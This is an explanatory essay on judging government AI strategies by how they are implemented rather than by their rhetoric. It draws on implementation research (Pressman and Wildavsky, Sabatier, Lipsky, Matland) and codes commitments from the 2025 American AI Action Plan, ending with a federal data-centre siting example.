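# Judging government AI strategies by implementation rather than rhetoric

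## What implementation research studies and what a national AI strategy is

A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for artificial intelligence, with goals and the actions meant to reach them. Implementation is everything officials and their partners do to put a policy into effect after a government adopts it. Implementation research, a branch of political science that took shape in the 1970s, studies how governments carry out their policies and why the results so often differ from what they announced.

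National AI strategies are recent. Canada and Finland had theirs as early as 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018, according to *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021), a survey for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Parr, Laws and colleagues (2025) noted on the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page that New Zealand was the last OECD member to publish one. By 2025, more than 75 existed worldwide, according to *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025), a World Bank handbook for governments that want to write one.

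National AI strategies overlap a good deal in content. Most governments say they want economic growth from AI and a fair spread of the benefits, and most mention ethical use. Some also seek a place in the world market, for instance as a "global test bed" for AI. The titles vary more, and include "strategy", "policy", "action plan" and "mission". Bjurman Bergman and Appaya would reserve "strategy" for the vision and priorities and "policy" for the specific rules and initiatives that follow from them, but they concede that people use the words interchangeably, and many of the published documents cover both the vision and the specifics.

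### A strategy beside a speech, a budget and a law

Suppose a government wants more people who can work with AI. In a speech, the prime minister can promise a nation of AI talent without giving any details. In a strategy, the government goes further by committing to train 10,000 workers within three years and giving the job to the education ministry. This is a real commitment, but it gives the ministry no new money or power over anyone. The ministry gets the money when the legislature passes a budget that funds the courses, and the power when a law, for example, requires public colleges to offer them.

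Governments often have one of these without the others. Nearly all EU member states have adopted AI strategies, but fewer than half have dedicated budgets for them, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The rest fund them through individual ministries or separate programmes. In the United States, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the key proposals in the White House's 2025 plan were only proposals. President Trump gave some of them legal effect by signing three executive orders to coincide with the launch. The orders covered faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI technology, and rules against ideological bias in the AI models the government buys. None of them covered the plan's proposals on AI literacy for workers, which were still recommendations at launch.

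Four plans and one law show how far such documents can differ:

- America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is a 23-page set of recommendations to federal agencies on innovation, infrastructure and international policy.
- The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is a list of 50 recommendations that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the British government, on matters from computing power to the use of AI in public services.
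- France's national AI strategy dates from 2018, and the government has since renewed it in further phases.
- The IndiaAI Mission, which the Indian cabinet approved in March 2024, is a spending programme for shared computing power, datasets, training and start-ups.
- The EU AI Act is a law and serves as a contrast, because it puts binding duties on companies and public bodies, with fines for breaking them, while the plans mostly hand tasks to a government's own departments.

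### Implementation, outputs and outcomes

Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) gave one of the first formal definitions of implementation in *The Policy Implementation Process*. They defined it as actions by public and private individuals or groups that are aimed at objectives set in an earlier policy decision. In their account, implementation begins only after a legislature has passed a law and committed funds, or a court has ruled.

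That starting point suited the American social programmes they had in mind, but it suits AI strategies badly, because a government adopts a strategy by publishing it, often before securing the money. If implementation began only after funding, a strategy that never got any funding could never fail at implementation. It makes more sense to count implementation from adoption and to treat the search for money as part of it.

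In the training programme, implementation covers everything from the ministry's first request for funds to the last day of teaching, including hiring staff, signing agreements with colleges, writing a syllabus and finding students. This work results in outputs, which are things a government produces directly or pays someone else to produce, such as a syllabus or a funded course place. An outcome is a change in the world that the outputs were meant to cause, in this case workers being able to do things with AI that they could not do before.

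The implementation gap is the difference between what a policy promised and what the government carried out. If the ministry promised 10,000 places and the colleges ran courses for 4,000 people, the gap is 6,000 places. Closing it would not settle the matter, since 10,000 people can sit through a course and learn very little. Van Meter and Van Horn drew the same line in other words. They called the delivery of the promised services "performance" and the consequences "impact", and they warned that officials can carry out a policy effectively and still change nothing, because the policy was a poor idea to begin with. (The political scientists Stephen Linder and Guy Peters later built a critique of the field on that possibility.)

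People often confuse outputs with outcomes, most easily when the activity is training. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for development organisations, warns that some definitions count the knowledge people gain on a course as an output. The confusion appears in Rwanda's National AI Policy of 2023. Its first priority area is skills, with six activities, a lead institution for each, and a timetable covering five financial years. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya present it as a simple and clear example, and it is both on who does what by when. But the stated "output" is a highly skilled workforce, which is an outcome by the handbook's definitions, and the indicator for it is the number of professionals trained. If that means people who finished a course, the government could meet its target without learning whether anyone had become more skilled.

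### How the field began

Implementation research grew out of disappointment with the Great Society, a large set of American social programmes, including the War on Poverty, that President Lyndon Johnson's administration launched in the 1960s. Many of the programmes delivered much less than their sponsors had hoped, and observers tended to blame the plans. Van Meter and Van Horn thought this was often unfair. They cited one analyst, Levine, who judged in 1968 that most of the War on Poverty's troubles came from how it was administered.

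Failure was harder to explain in programmes that met little opposition. Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), the book that started the field, examined one of these, a federal effort to create jobs for members of ethnic minorities in Oakland, California. The effort had money and goodwill behind it but produced few jobs. Part of the book's subtitle reads "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All". A year earlier, Martha Derthick had published a study of the Johnson administration's attempt to build new communities on federally owned land in American cities, subtitled "Why a Federal Program Failed".

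Van Meter and Van Horn gave three reasons why political scientists had paid so little attention to implementation. The first was a naive assumption that once a government has made a policy, officials will carry it out and get roughly the results policy-makers expected, which makes implementation seem like a series of dull chores. The second was the budgeting methods of the 1960s, which focused analysts on choices between programmes in Washington rather than on the offices that had to run them. The third was that implementation is hard to study. Legislators' votes are recorded, but administrators' decisions are hard to isolate, and an observer may have to follow them for years. Anyone who ranks countries by whether they have published an AI strategy is still making the naive assumption.

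The first case studies of implementation were so gloomy that the field was nicknamed "misery research" (Nilsen, Ståhl and colleagues, 2013, *Never the twain shall meet*). Some of the gloom may have come from ending the studies too early. Most researchers followed a programme for four to six years, according to Sabatier (1986) in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*. He noted that American federal aid for the schooling of disadvantaged children and France's university institutes of technology both looked like failures at first, but looked better after a decade in which their supporters had found the faults and worked on them.

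By that standard all the AI plans are young, and even France's is less than ten years old. But the same patience may not suit AI. A skills programme that starts to work well only in its tenth year may by then be teaching people to use obsolete tools.

Hill and Hupe (2002), in *Implementing Public Policy*, date the most intense academic debate from 1973 to about the end of the 1980s. Much of it was about where a researcher should begin. Activity declined in the 1990s, which Nilsen and colleagues attribute partly to governments' growing reliance on markets. They also found researchers asking many of the same questions under newer labels such as "governance".

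### The view from the top

Top-down researchers start with a policy decision, usually a law. They ask how far officials and the people it targeted acted in line with it, how far it met its objectives over time, and why. They try to measure and explain departures from the lawmakers' goals.

Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian developed the best-known version, which has six conditions for effective implementation. Lawmakers can meet three of them in the decision itself: clear and consistent objectives, a sound theory of how the measures will bring about the result, and legal arrangements that push officials and others to comply. The other three depend on what happens later: the officials in charge must be committed and capable, interest groups and politicians must keep supporting the programme, and economic or social upheaval must not undermine that support or the theory.

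Starting here gives the researcher a fixed standard, drawn from the formal decision rather than the talk around it. Sabatier gives the example of the Open University, the British distance-learning university. Critics called it a failure because it did not meet the needs of working-class students, but in his view they had mistaken its objectives. Many arguments about AI plans probably involve a similar mistake, with one side judging the minister's speech and the other judging the document.

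After some two dozen case studies, Sabatier also concluded that he had been wrong to insist on clear and consistent objectives in his framework, since very few programmes have them. Most have several partly conflicting goals. Norway's regional colleges, for example, had to serve their own districts and also fit into a national system of credits and research review. After ten years they were satisfactory on every count but excellent on very few, and he was inclined to treat that as success. Richard Matland later built a model of implementation around how vague and how contested a policy's goals are.

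### The view from the front line

The bottom-up view starts with the people who deal with the public. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, called them street-level bureaucrats. They include teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers, who deliver a policy and have some freedom in how they do it. The reference publisher EBSCO dates the phrase to 1969, and Lipsky popularized it in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. These officials decide case by case who gets what. Lipsky suggested they could reasonably be called policy makers, because their choices add up to the policy that citizens experience.

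In the training programme, the street-level bureaucrats are the employment adviser who decides which jobseekers to put forward for a course and the college lecturer who decides what to teach on it. If the lecturer finds that the students cannot yet use a spreadsheet and spends half the course teaching them, then half of what the national AI skills policy delivers in that town is spreadsheet training.

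Benny Hjern and colleagues in Berlin turned this outlook into a method. They picked a local problem, asked the people dealing with it about their goals and contacts, and followed the contacts upwards until they had mapped everyone who mattered. To study job training in Sweden, they began with unions, employment offices, local councils and firms. They concluded that success depended far more on the skills of particular individuals in local networks than on anything central government did.

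Research of this kind can find what a top-down study would probably miss because it starts from the government's programmes. Kenneth Hanf, another member of the group, studied pollution control in the Netherlands and found that energy policy and fuel prices affected what firms did more than the government's pollution programmes did.

Sabatier, who admitted that he was not a neutral judge, objected that the method takes too much for granted. If Hjern's group had studied California's coastal commissions, which control building along the shore, they would have found officials who cared about the environment but missed that the law's drafters had arranged the appointments to get such officials.

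### What would count as success

In the example of the 10,000 training places, a top-down researcher would call the programme a success if the ministry opened the places on time, the colleges taught roughly the course that the strategy described, and the workers gained the skills. The researcher would count the spreadsheet class as a departure from the strategy, then ask whether the ministry had given the colleges too little money or too little reason to comply.

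A bottom-up researcher would start in the town, asking employers how they find people who can work with AI and who helps them. The lecturer's improvised class might turn out to be the most useful help available, in which case it counts as a success, whatever the strategy said. Or the employers might train their own staff with help from a software supplier and have never heard of the national programme. The ministry could then report 10,000 places filled and have made almost no difference there.

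Top-down researchers tend to overrate the programme they came to study, while bottom-up researchers have no agreed standard for judging results. Sabatier complained that bottom-up researchers could judge by more or less anything relevant to the problem. This second weakness matters more when holding a government to its own plan, because an evaluator who can choose any standard will always find some success. There is therefore a good case for starting with the government's commitments, then going to the front line to find out what happened to them and whether they mattered.

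How much weight an evaluation should give the front line depends on which part of the strategy it is judging. Sabatier thought the top-down approach worked best where one public programme dominates a field, and the bottom-up approach where many public and private bodies share it, as in job training. A national AI strategy usually covers both kinds of field. If one agency is to build one public supercomputer, an evaluator can learn most of what matters by comparing what was promised with what was built. To judge a skills programme, the evaluator has to visit the colleges that deliver it.

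## Turning a plan's goals into commitments that can be checked

To hold a government to its AI strategy, an assessor first has to find the commitments in it, because much of the text contains none. The White House opened America's AI Action Plan by describing a race for global dominance, an industrial revolution and a renaissance, and no one can assign these to a department. The commitments come later, in bulleted lists headed "Recommended Policy Actions". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a page in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces them.

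### Dividing the text into units

A useful unit is a single action that someone could complete while leaving everything else undone. A bullet may contain several such actions or repeat one listed elsewhere. In one bullet, the White House asked the Department of Labor to pay for the rapid retraining of workers who lose their jobs to AI, to issue guidance that helps states identify such workers, and to issue guidance on how states may use an existing fund for the purpose. The department could publish both sets of guidance without retraining anyone, so an assessor should record three commitments. A recommendation to build and update AI evaluations for national security appears word for word under both frontier models and biosecurity, so anyone who counts bullets will count it twice.

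Choices like these probably explain why readers disagree about how many actions the plan contains. InfoQ's *The White House Releases National AI Strategy Focused on Innovation, Infrastructure* (2025) gives more than 90, while *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives 103. Either figure is defensible, but a claim that the government has completed some percentage of its plan means little until the assessor explains how they divided the text into actions.

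For each unit, the assessor then records five things:

- who must act
- what they must do
- by when
- with what money
- what observation would show that they had done it

If the text has no answer, the assessor leaves the field blank, because filling it with a sensible guess would mean grading a better plan than the one the government published. In the example of the 10,000 training places, the strategy provides answers for the first three fields but not for the money. The observation field is also blank, because the strategy doesn't specify whether a worker counts as trained after finishing the course or after passing a test.

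Few governments have included performance indicators or milestones in their AI strategies, according to *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025). Within the EU, the paper names only Finland, France and Hungary as having indicators for policy outcomes. Argentina's 2019 plan, however, has 79 actions and more than 70 indicators.

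Pelissari and colleagues also developed a way to add indicators afterwards and tried it on Brazil's strategy. They took 56 indicators from a Brazilian research organisation, compared them with those in the strategies of a dozen other countries, and ended up with 30 that Brazil could collect. They then marked whether each indicator matched each of the strategy's nine themes. The government will struggle to show progress on a theme with few matches. An indicator that many countries use but matches none of the themes may point to something the strategy overlooked.

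This works well for checking coverage, but it can't replace the fifth field. A national indicator such as the number of AI graduates can rise for reasons unrelated to the strategy. To check a commitment, the assessor needs evidence that would probably not exist if the responsible agency had done nothing.

### What different verbs commit an agency to

Whether anyone can check a recommendation depends largely on its verb. Recommendations to "issue", "publish" or "convene" something are easy to check. For example, the White House wanted the Treasury to issue guidance clarifying that many AI training programmes may qualify as a tax-free benefit from employers under Section 132 of the tax code, and readers can check whether the Treasury has issued it.

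"Establish" is harder to check, because an agency can establish something while doing very little. The Department of Labor could establish the plan's AI Workforce Research Hub by hiring fifty economists or by putting up a web page. The plan adds that the hub would produce "recurring analyses", which helps because an assessor can look for a second report as well as a first.

A commitment to "support" something barely constrains anyone, because almost any action satisfies it. Federal science agencies are to support the development of the science of evaluating AI models, and either running a large research programme or sending someone to a conference would count.

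"Explore" may be worse, since officials can explore an idea without leaving any trace. The White House recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House bodies explore using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips are not in "countries of concern". If nothing comes of it, the officials can truthfully report that they explored it. An assessor could fairly ask for a written conclusion with reasons, but the plan doesn't require one.

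In some recommendations, one agency must act but others need only consider acting. The Justice Department is to issue guidance to agencies that hold hearings, telling them to explore adopting a standard for deepfake evidence. It can do this in full even if no agency adopts the standard. Qualifiers can also weaken a commitment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate", so it may comply even if it publishes nothing.

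### How CSET and Stanford HAI read the American plan

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, made a public tracker of the plan's key provisions. According to CSET (2025), it covers who is responsible for each provision, which organisations are to support them, and what type of action they should take. *The Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (Kinoshita and Hoffmann, 2025) introduced the tracker as a breakdown of the plan into "specific government deliverables".

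Separating the responsible body from the supporting ones is useful because the plan often lists several agencies together, and each can wait for the others to act. Sorting by type of action lets a reader pick out all the promised guidance documents, for example, and look for them. The three things CSET describes don't include funding or proof of completion, so the tracker is best for working out whom to ask and what to ask for.

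Stanford HAI's analysis, published the day after the plan came out, found that none of the recommended actions had an implementation timeline, around a third had no lead agency, and the White House had not made clear whether there would be new funding.

The same analysis describes many of the provisions as "concrete with tangible outcomes", such as requests for information, guidance documents and research hubs. That sounds like a contradiction, but it mostly reflects different fields. A recommendation can be quite definite about what an agency should produce and leave out who is in charge of it and when it is due. (There is one small exception on timing, a set of meetings that CAISI is to hold at least twice a year, although this is a frequency rather than a deadline.)

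Stanford HAI was describing the plan as published, and a government can add missing details later. The plan sets no date for a programme to export American AI technology, but an executive order issued the same day gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set it up, as CSET noted. The assessor should therefore update the coding when new orders or budgets appear, and record which document each entry came from so that the plan isn't credited with details supplied elsewhere.

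### Two recommendations, field by field

The table codes two recommendations from the plan's section on innovation. The first is about the meetings on AI evaluation (testing how well and how reliably AI systems perform). The second is about computing power. Start-ups and academics who need a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with large cloud companies, which most of them can't afford. The White House suggested that a market could help, like those for commodities, where buyers can purchase for immediate delivery (a spot market) or fix a price now for later delivery (a forward market).

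| Field | Meetings on AI evaluation | Market for computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | CAISI | The standards agency NIST, the White House science office and a National Science Foundation pilot, with industry; no lead |
| What they must do | Bring federal agencies and researchers together to share lessons on building evaluations | "Accelerate the maturation of a healthy financial market for compute" |
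| By when | At least twice a year; no start date | Blank |
| With what money | Blank | Blank |
| What would show it was done | Two dated meetings within twelve months, attended by both groups | Blank |

Even the precise recommendation has gaps, but people can tell if CAISI fails to carry it out. If CAISI holds only one meeting in a year, they can conclude that it has fallen short without debating what the White House meant.

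People have to agree on what the plan's goal for a computing market means before they can check whether it was met. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) looked for a federal spot or forward market and found none. That test is reasonable, but the Wilson Center had to choose it, because the plan only requires agencies to speed up a market's development and mentions spot and forward markets as examples from other goods. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and six financial institutions announced plans for private platforms to finance computing. An official could cite these plans as evidence that the market is maturing, and a critic could reply that the government had nothing to do with it. They might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the government had done what it promised.

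Being easy to check doesn't make a commitment important. Affordable computing power would probably help a start-up far more than two meetings a year, so an assessor who scores only what is easy to check will reward governments for promising small things. A precise commitment can even require no action. The White House recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, among other subjects, from its framework for managing AI risks, but according to CSET the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so NIST had nothing to remove on that point.

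### Matland's four types of implementation

Whether a vague commitment is a problem depends partly on whether people disagree about it. The political scientist Richard Matland built a model on this idea in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), classifying policies by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they provoke. He hoped to reconcile the top-down and bottom-up schools of implementation research.

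A policy can be ambiguous about its goals (what it is for) or its means (how to get there). Garashi, Steinke and Schafheutle (2021), in *A qualitative exploration of pharmacovigilance policy implementation in Jordan, Oman, and Kuwait*, use Matland's definition of conflict, which exists when several organisations see a policy as affecting their interests and hold incompatible views of it. Coleman, Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation*, stress that there can also be conflict within the policy itself, even one with broad political support, if achieving one of its goals rules out another. Rating ambiguity and conflict each as high or low gives four types.

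**Administrative implementation** has low ambiguity and low conflict, meaning that people know how to reach the goal and accept it. The result therefore depends on whether the central authority has the resources it needs (money, information and sanctions), and tends to be similar from place to place. *Understanding the implementation of evidence-informed policies and practices from a policy perspective*, a review of the research, gives the eradication of smallpox as an example. The Treasury's guidance on AI training also fits here, since it involves one department, one document and no obvious opponent. If the guidance is late, an assessor should check for a staff shortage before looking for opposition.

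**Political implementation** has low ambiguity and high conflict. Everyone understands the goal but some oppose it, so the result depends on who has the power to impose or resist it. The review's example is public transit. In the American plan, new export controls on the component systems of chip-making equipment fit this category. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of the major machines, and extending this to components is easy to understand. But foreign companies could sell components that American companies are barred from selling, and the White House clearly expected some resistance, because it suggested secondary tariffs to bring allies into line.

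**Experimental implementation** has high ambiguity and low conflict. Few people object to the policy, but nobody knows quite what it will look like, so results depend on local conditions and on who takes part, and they vary a lot between sites. Head Start, the American programme for young children, is the standard case. The plan's equivalent is its proposal for "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, where companies and researchers could test AI tools with regulators' help. A sandbox for hospital software in Ohio may have little in common with one for banks in New York.

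**Symbolic implementation** occurs when a policy involves high ambiguity and high conflict. People care about what the policy stands for but disagree about what it requires, so the strength of local coalitions determines what happens at each site. The review's example is the creation of youth employment agencies. "Symbolic" is slightly misleading, because a lot may happen, and the symbol may influence officials who enforce other rules.

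The plan's clearest example is its recommendation that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a copy of the plan annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, Caleb Withers suggested that civil servants would find this hard to apply, since bias "can be in the eye of the beholder". He added that models often pick up leanings from their training data that the developer didn't choose. Officials would therefore have to judge both whether a bias existed and whether it was "top-down". One agency might accept a written assurance from the seller while another runs its own tests, depending on whether lawyers, technical staff or political appointees have the most influence in each.

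Matland thought of both scales as continuous, and some commitments fall between types. The White House also wanted agencies to restrict AI funding for states with burdensome AI regulations. This is contested, as Congress had just dropped a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a bill. The use of funding to influence states is clear, but the meaning of "burdensome" is not. Vivek Chilukuri, another CNAS researcher, observed that the effect would depend on how broadly the administration interpreted "AI-related".

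An assessor also can't measure ambiguity just by reading the document. Garashi and colleagues interviewed 56 people about systems for monitoring the safety of medicines in three Arab countries that had all adopted the same regional guideline. People in Jordan and Oman mostly found their national policy clear. In Kuwait, all the officials in charge called it clear, but many of the drug company staff who had to follow it disagreed. The researchers attributed the difference to factors such as training, timelines, monitoring and guidance from senior officials. The person who wrote an AI plan is therefore a poor judge of its clarity, and an assessor would do better to ask someone who has to carry it out.

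### Choosing a fair test

Coleman and colleagues list several things that Matland thought success could mean. Agencies might comply with the policy's directives, achieve its goals or meet specific indicators. Local people might achieve their own goals, or the political climate around the programme might improve. The four types help an assessor choose among these meanings.

When a plan's goals are clear, it is fair to judge agencies by whether they did what it says, even on contested policies. If the Commerce Department drops the new export controls under pressure, the assessor can explain how that happened, but the department still didn't do what the plan recommended.

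Where a plan's goals are vague but uncontested, its text gives assessors little to check implementation against, so it makes more sense to ask what people learned across sites. For the sandboxes, that means asking whether they measured results in comparable ways, whether the unsuccessful ones reported what went wrong, and whether later ones changed anything as a result. The White House expects participants to share their data and results openly, which gives assessors a basis for answering these questions.

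Officials in England's National Health Service ended up judging one experiment by the wrong test. The three-year Vanguard programme paid selected areas to develop their own ways of joining up hospital, community and social care. National officials deliberately left the details open, and local staff were enthusiastic. But the officials came to judge the pilots on an increasingly narrow set of measures, such as emergency admissions and days in hospital beds. These had not been among the programme's original goals, yet funding after the second year depended on them. One interviewee told Coleman and colleagues that some areas hadn't yet set up the work that was meant to produce the results.

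The areas responded by looking for good-news stories. The health service announced a national roll-out before anyone had defined a model to roll out, and the frameworks it eventually published were still vague. Coleman and colleagues concluded that the programme had only appeared to be low in conflict. Its leaders had two incompatible aims, which were to let every area choose its own approach and to produce standard models for others to copy. A government that opens AI sandboxes and expects a national template within two years may have the same problem.

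Neither test works well for symbolic implementation. The assessor can instead report who prevailed in each agency and what they did, then argue openly about whether those actions were good. A fidelity score for the ideological bias rule would mostly measure how closely an agency shared the assessor's idea of bias.

Coleman and colleagues report complaints that Matland's model does not predict how implementers will behave, and that people use "implementation" to mean the process, the output or the outcome. The first complaint matters less if assessors use the model only as a guide to choosing a test. The second is a real problem, so an assessor has to specify which of the three they are judging. A commitment can also change type over time. If officials later define ideological bias in detail, the rule on buying models will become less ambiguous but remain just as contested.

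### When vagueness is useful and when it is an excuse

Some people will object that this coding penalises governments for sensible ambiguity. Matland did not think ambiguity was necessarily a flaw, since it helps people who disagree to adopt a policy together. *Using a Stages Model to Reveal the Politics*, a commentary on health policy, takes a more cynical view, arguing that policy-makers use ambiguous policies to appeal to conflicting groups at once, and vague goals to hide the contested ones they really have. Either way, a plan that had to be precise about everything might never get published.

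A better reason for a plan to leave out some details is that AI changes quickly. If the White House had listed the exact tests that CAISI must run on the most advanced models, much of the list would have been out of date within a year. It was wiser to recommend that CAISI and its partners build evaluations and update them "as necessary".

But the pace of technology only excuses vagueness about what to do, not about who is in charge. The White House didn't specify who was in charge of about a third of its recommendations. A deadline can also leave the outcome open. For example, the White House could have recommended that the Commerce Department report within six months on whether location checks on chips are workable. The department could still have concluded that they aren't, and an assessor could have checked whether it reported on time.

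The argument from agreement is weakest when the agreement is not real. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered school authorities to desegregate "with all deliberate speed" but set no deadline. The vague wording left the conflict unsettled, and Southern states used it to justify delay. Many of them had little school integration until the late 1960s.

Vagueness causes problems even when nobody is resisting a policy, because people lower down have to work out what to do. *Out of sync* draws on interviews with 45 people involved in a hospital funding reform in Ontario and finds that they had different ideas of what the reform was. *Toward a framework of ambiguity* links loosely defined duties in Chinese healthcare to confusion and exhaustion among frontline staff. These problems may be acceptable if someone is collecting the lessons and will use them to make the policy clearer. If nobody has that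 job, a government can't justify a vague policy by saying it needs room to adapt.

That defence is also hard to apply to the American plan as a whole. One of the people who worked on it wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that they had set out to say what the federal government should do today with the tools it already had. The White House said the plan set out "clear policy goals for near-term execution".

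## How the number of required agreements affects delivery

Once an assessor knows what a plan commits an agency to do, the next step is to find out how many other people must agree before the agency can do it. If many people must agree, even a clear and funded commitment can achieve very little. Pressman and Wildavsky drew this lesson from the federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, and quantified it.

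### What happened in Oakland

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a new agency in the US Commerce Department, announced in 1966 that it would put about $23 million into Oakland and create 3,000 jobs. In one of the main projects, the Port of Oakland, a local public body, would build an aircraft maintenance hangar with federal money and lease it to World Airways. In return, the airline would hire local people who had been out of work for a long time, most of them from ethnic minorities. Many lacked the skills for the work, so somebody also had to train them.

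Despite the general goodwill, the partners struggled to agree on terms. The EDA wanted the right to take money back if World Airways didn't hire the people it was supposed to. The airline refused and would only attach a hiring plan to the contract. In 1968 the Port estimated that it would need nearly $5 million more and asked the EDA to pay. The EDA used the request to press for firmer promises on hiring, then rejected the request early in 1969. Around the same time, the airline replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. Nobody signed the contracts for the hangar's architectural plans until mid-1971.

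The training scheme never started. It needed approval from the airline, the EDA, California's employment department, and units within the federal Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). They negotiated for nearly two years before HEW vetoed it. Based on the evidence in Pressman and Wildavsky's book, the EDA's programme had produced perhaps 100 jobs by the end of 1971, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

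Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed this. He told the *New York Times* that a marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, found it hard to settle the matter because the regular employment figures covered five counties, which would have hidden any change in Oakland. If the mayor's figure is correct, much of the programme deserves a better reputation, though the hangar and the training scheme do not.

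Miernyk also gives reasons to doubt that the number of agreements explains everything. The EDA had picked a very difficult target, since many of Oakland's unemployed young people had left school without basic skills. It sent a special task force to speed things up, but its staff in Washington apparently didn't share the urgency. As O'Toole points out in *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the story afterwards, so the Oakland case illustrates the theory but can't test it.

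### The arithmetic of 70 agreements

Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes of the failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 30 decision points, at which the Oakland programme could continue only if people agreed. Several participants often had to agree at the same decision point, so Pressman and Wildavsky also counted each participant's required agreement as a separate clearance point, which gave a total of 70.

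If each participant agrees independently with probability *p*, and the programme needs all of them to agree, the chance of getting two agreements is *p* × *p* and the chance of getting *n* is *p*ⁿ. The table gives the results for Oakland's 70 agreements and the number of agreements at which the chance of success falls below one half.

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Agreements needed to fall below one half |
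|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 0.0000002 | 4 |

A programme that needs 70 agreements, each 95% likely, would succeed about once in 36 attempts. For a 90% chance of success, each agreement would have to be about 99.85% likely. A programme can therefore fail with no real opponents, which is roughly what seems to have happened in Oakland. Hill and Hupe note that some people blame this calculation for the pessimism of much later implementation research.

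### Why programmes succeed more often than this

Governments do build complicated things, although Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic implies that they almost never would. Elinor Bowen argued in 1982 that the two had used too little of probability theory, and that officials have several ways to improve the odds.

The simplest way to raise the chance of agreement is to ask again. If a participant agrees with probability 0.80 on each independent try, the chance of three refusals is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. Three tries therefore raise the chance of each agreement to 0.992, and the chance of all 70 from almost nothing to about 0.57. A fourth try would raise the chance of all 70 to about 0.89.

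Persistence takes time, though. If each try takes a month and the agreements have to come one after another, 70 of them would take more than seven years. The tries may not be independent either. Someone who refused because they were busy may agree next month, but someone who thinks the scheme is a bad idea will probably refuse again.

Officials can also bundle agreements. If they can combine the 70 into ten packages, and each package has the same 0.80 chance of going through as a single agreement, the overall chance of success rises to about 0.11, or to 0.92 with three tries for each package. That assumption is generous, because a bigger package gives people more to object to. But it also lets them trade, with one side giving way on cost, for example, and the other on hiring.

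Another tactic is to start a bandwagon. Suppose the first ten participants each agree with probability 0.80, and the other 60, seeing that the project is going ahead, each agree with probability 0.99. The chance that all 70 agree is then about 0.06, which is still low but more than 300,000 times higher than before.

Finally, officials can shrink the policy so that it needs fewer agreements. This is the most misleading tactic for anyone judging results. The EDA could have avoided two years of negotiation by dropping the training scheme, and might have got its hangar sooner, but few of the people it wanted to help would have been qualified to work there.

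Hill and Hupe report Bowen's broader point that agencies and companies usually deal with each other repeatedly. Someone who blocks a project today may need a favour next year, so cooperation is more likely than among strangers who meet once. Hill and Hupe suggest that game theory, the study of how people choose when the result depends on others' choices, may suit the problem better than multiplying probabilities.

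In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) re-examined the paradox and concluded that the original "proof" depended on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities had no empirical basis, and that the model fitted only one special case of implementation. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, whereas Pressman and Wildavsky had treated each agreement as separate.

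### What happens when agreements are linked

Whether agreements are linked can matter more than how many there are. If 70 agreements are independent and each has a 0.95 chance, the chance of getting them all is 0.028, as in the table. But suppose they all depend partly on whether the president backs the project, and the probability of that is 0.8. Each participant agrees with probability 0.99 if the president backs it and 0.79 if not. The average is still 0.95, but the chance of getting all 70 is now about 0.40, because most of the refusals occur together in the cases where the president doesn't back the project and it would almost certainly fail anyway.

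Links between agreements can also make delivery less likely. If one participant's agreement puts another off, two agreements with an 80% chance each may both come through only 60% of the time, compared with 64% if they were independent. The EDA faced something like this in Oakland, where World Airways disliked the terms that would have satisfied the EDA's own officials about hiring.

An assessor will rarely know any of these probabilities, so publishing a precise estimate of a plan's chances would be a mistake. The arithmetic is more useful for identifying which agreements a project needs, which are likely to fail together, and how much time officials have to ask again after a refusal.

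### The data centre at Savannah River

America's AI Action Plan recommended making federal land available for data centres and the power plants to run them. One of the places the government chose is the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where it handles nuclear materials.

The Department of Energy (DOE) had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, before the plan came out. In July, it narrowed the list to four, including Savannah River (DOE, 2025). At the end of September, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) invited companies to submit proposals for Savannah River (NNSA, 2025). Almost ten months later, on 20 July 2026, it selected Amentum, an engineering company that does a lot of government work, to negotiate a lease in phases (NNSA, 2026). The project would combine a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, from natural gas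 at first and nuclear power later.

The department could take most of these steps by itself. The slowest step required it to wait for companies to bid and then choose between them. NNSA noted that the selection was not a final lease award, and the Wilson Center described the project the same way at the end of August. In December 2026, *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) still listed it among the planned projects.

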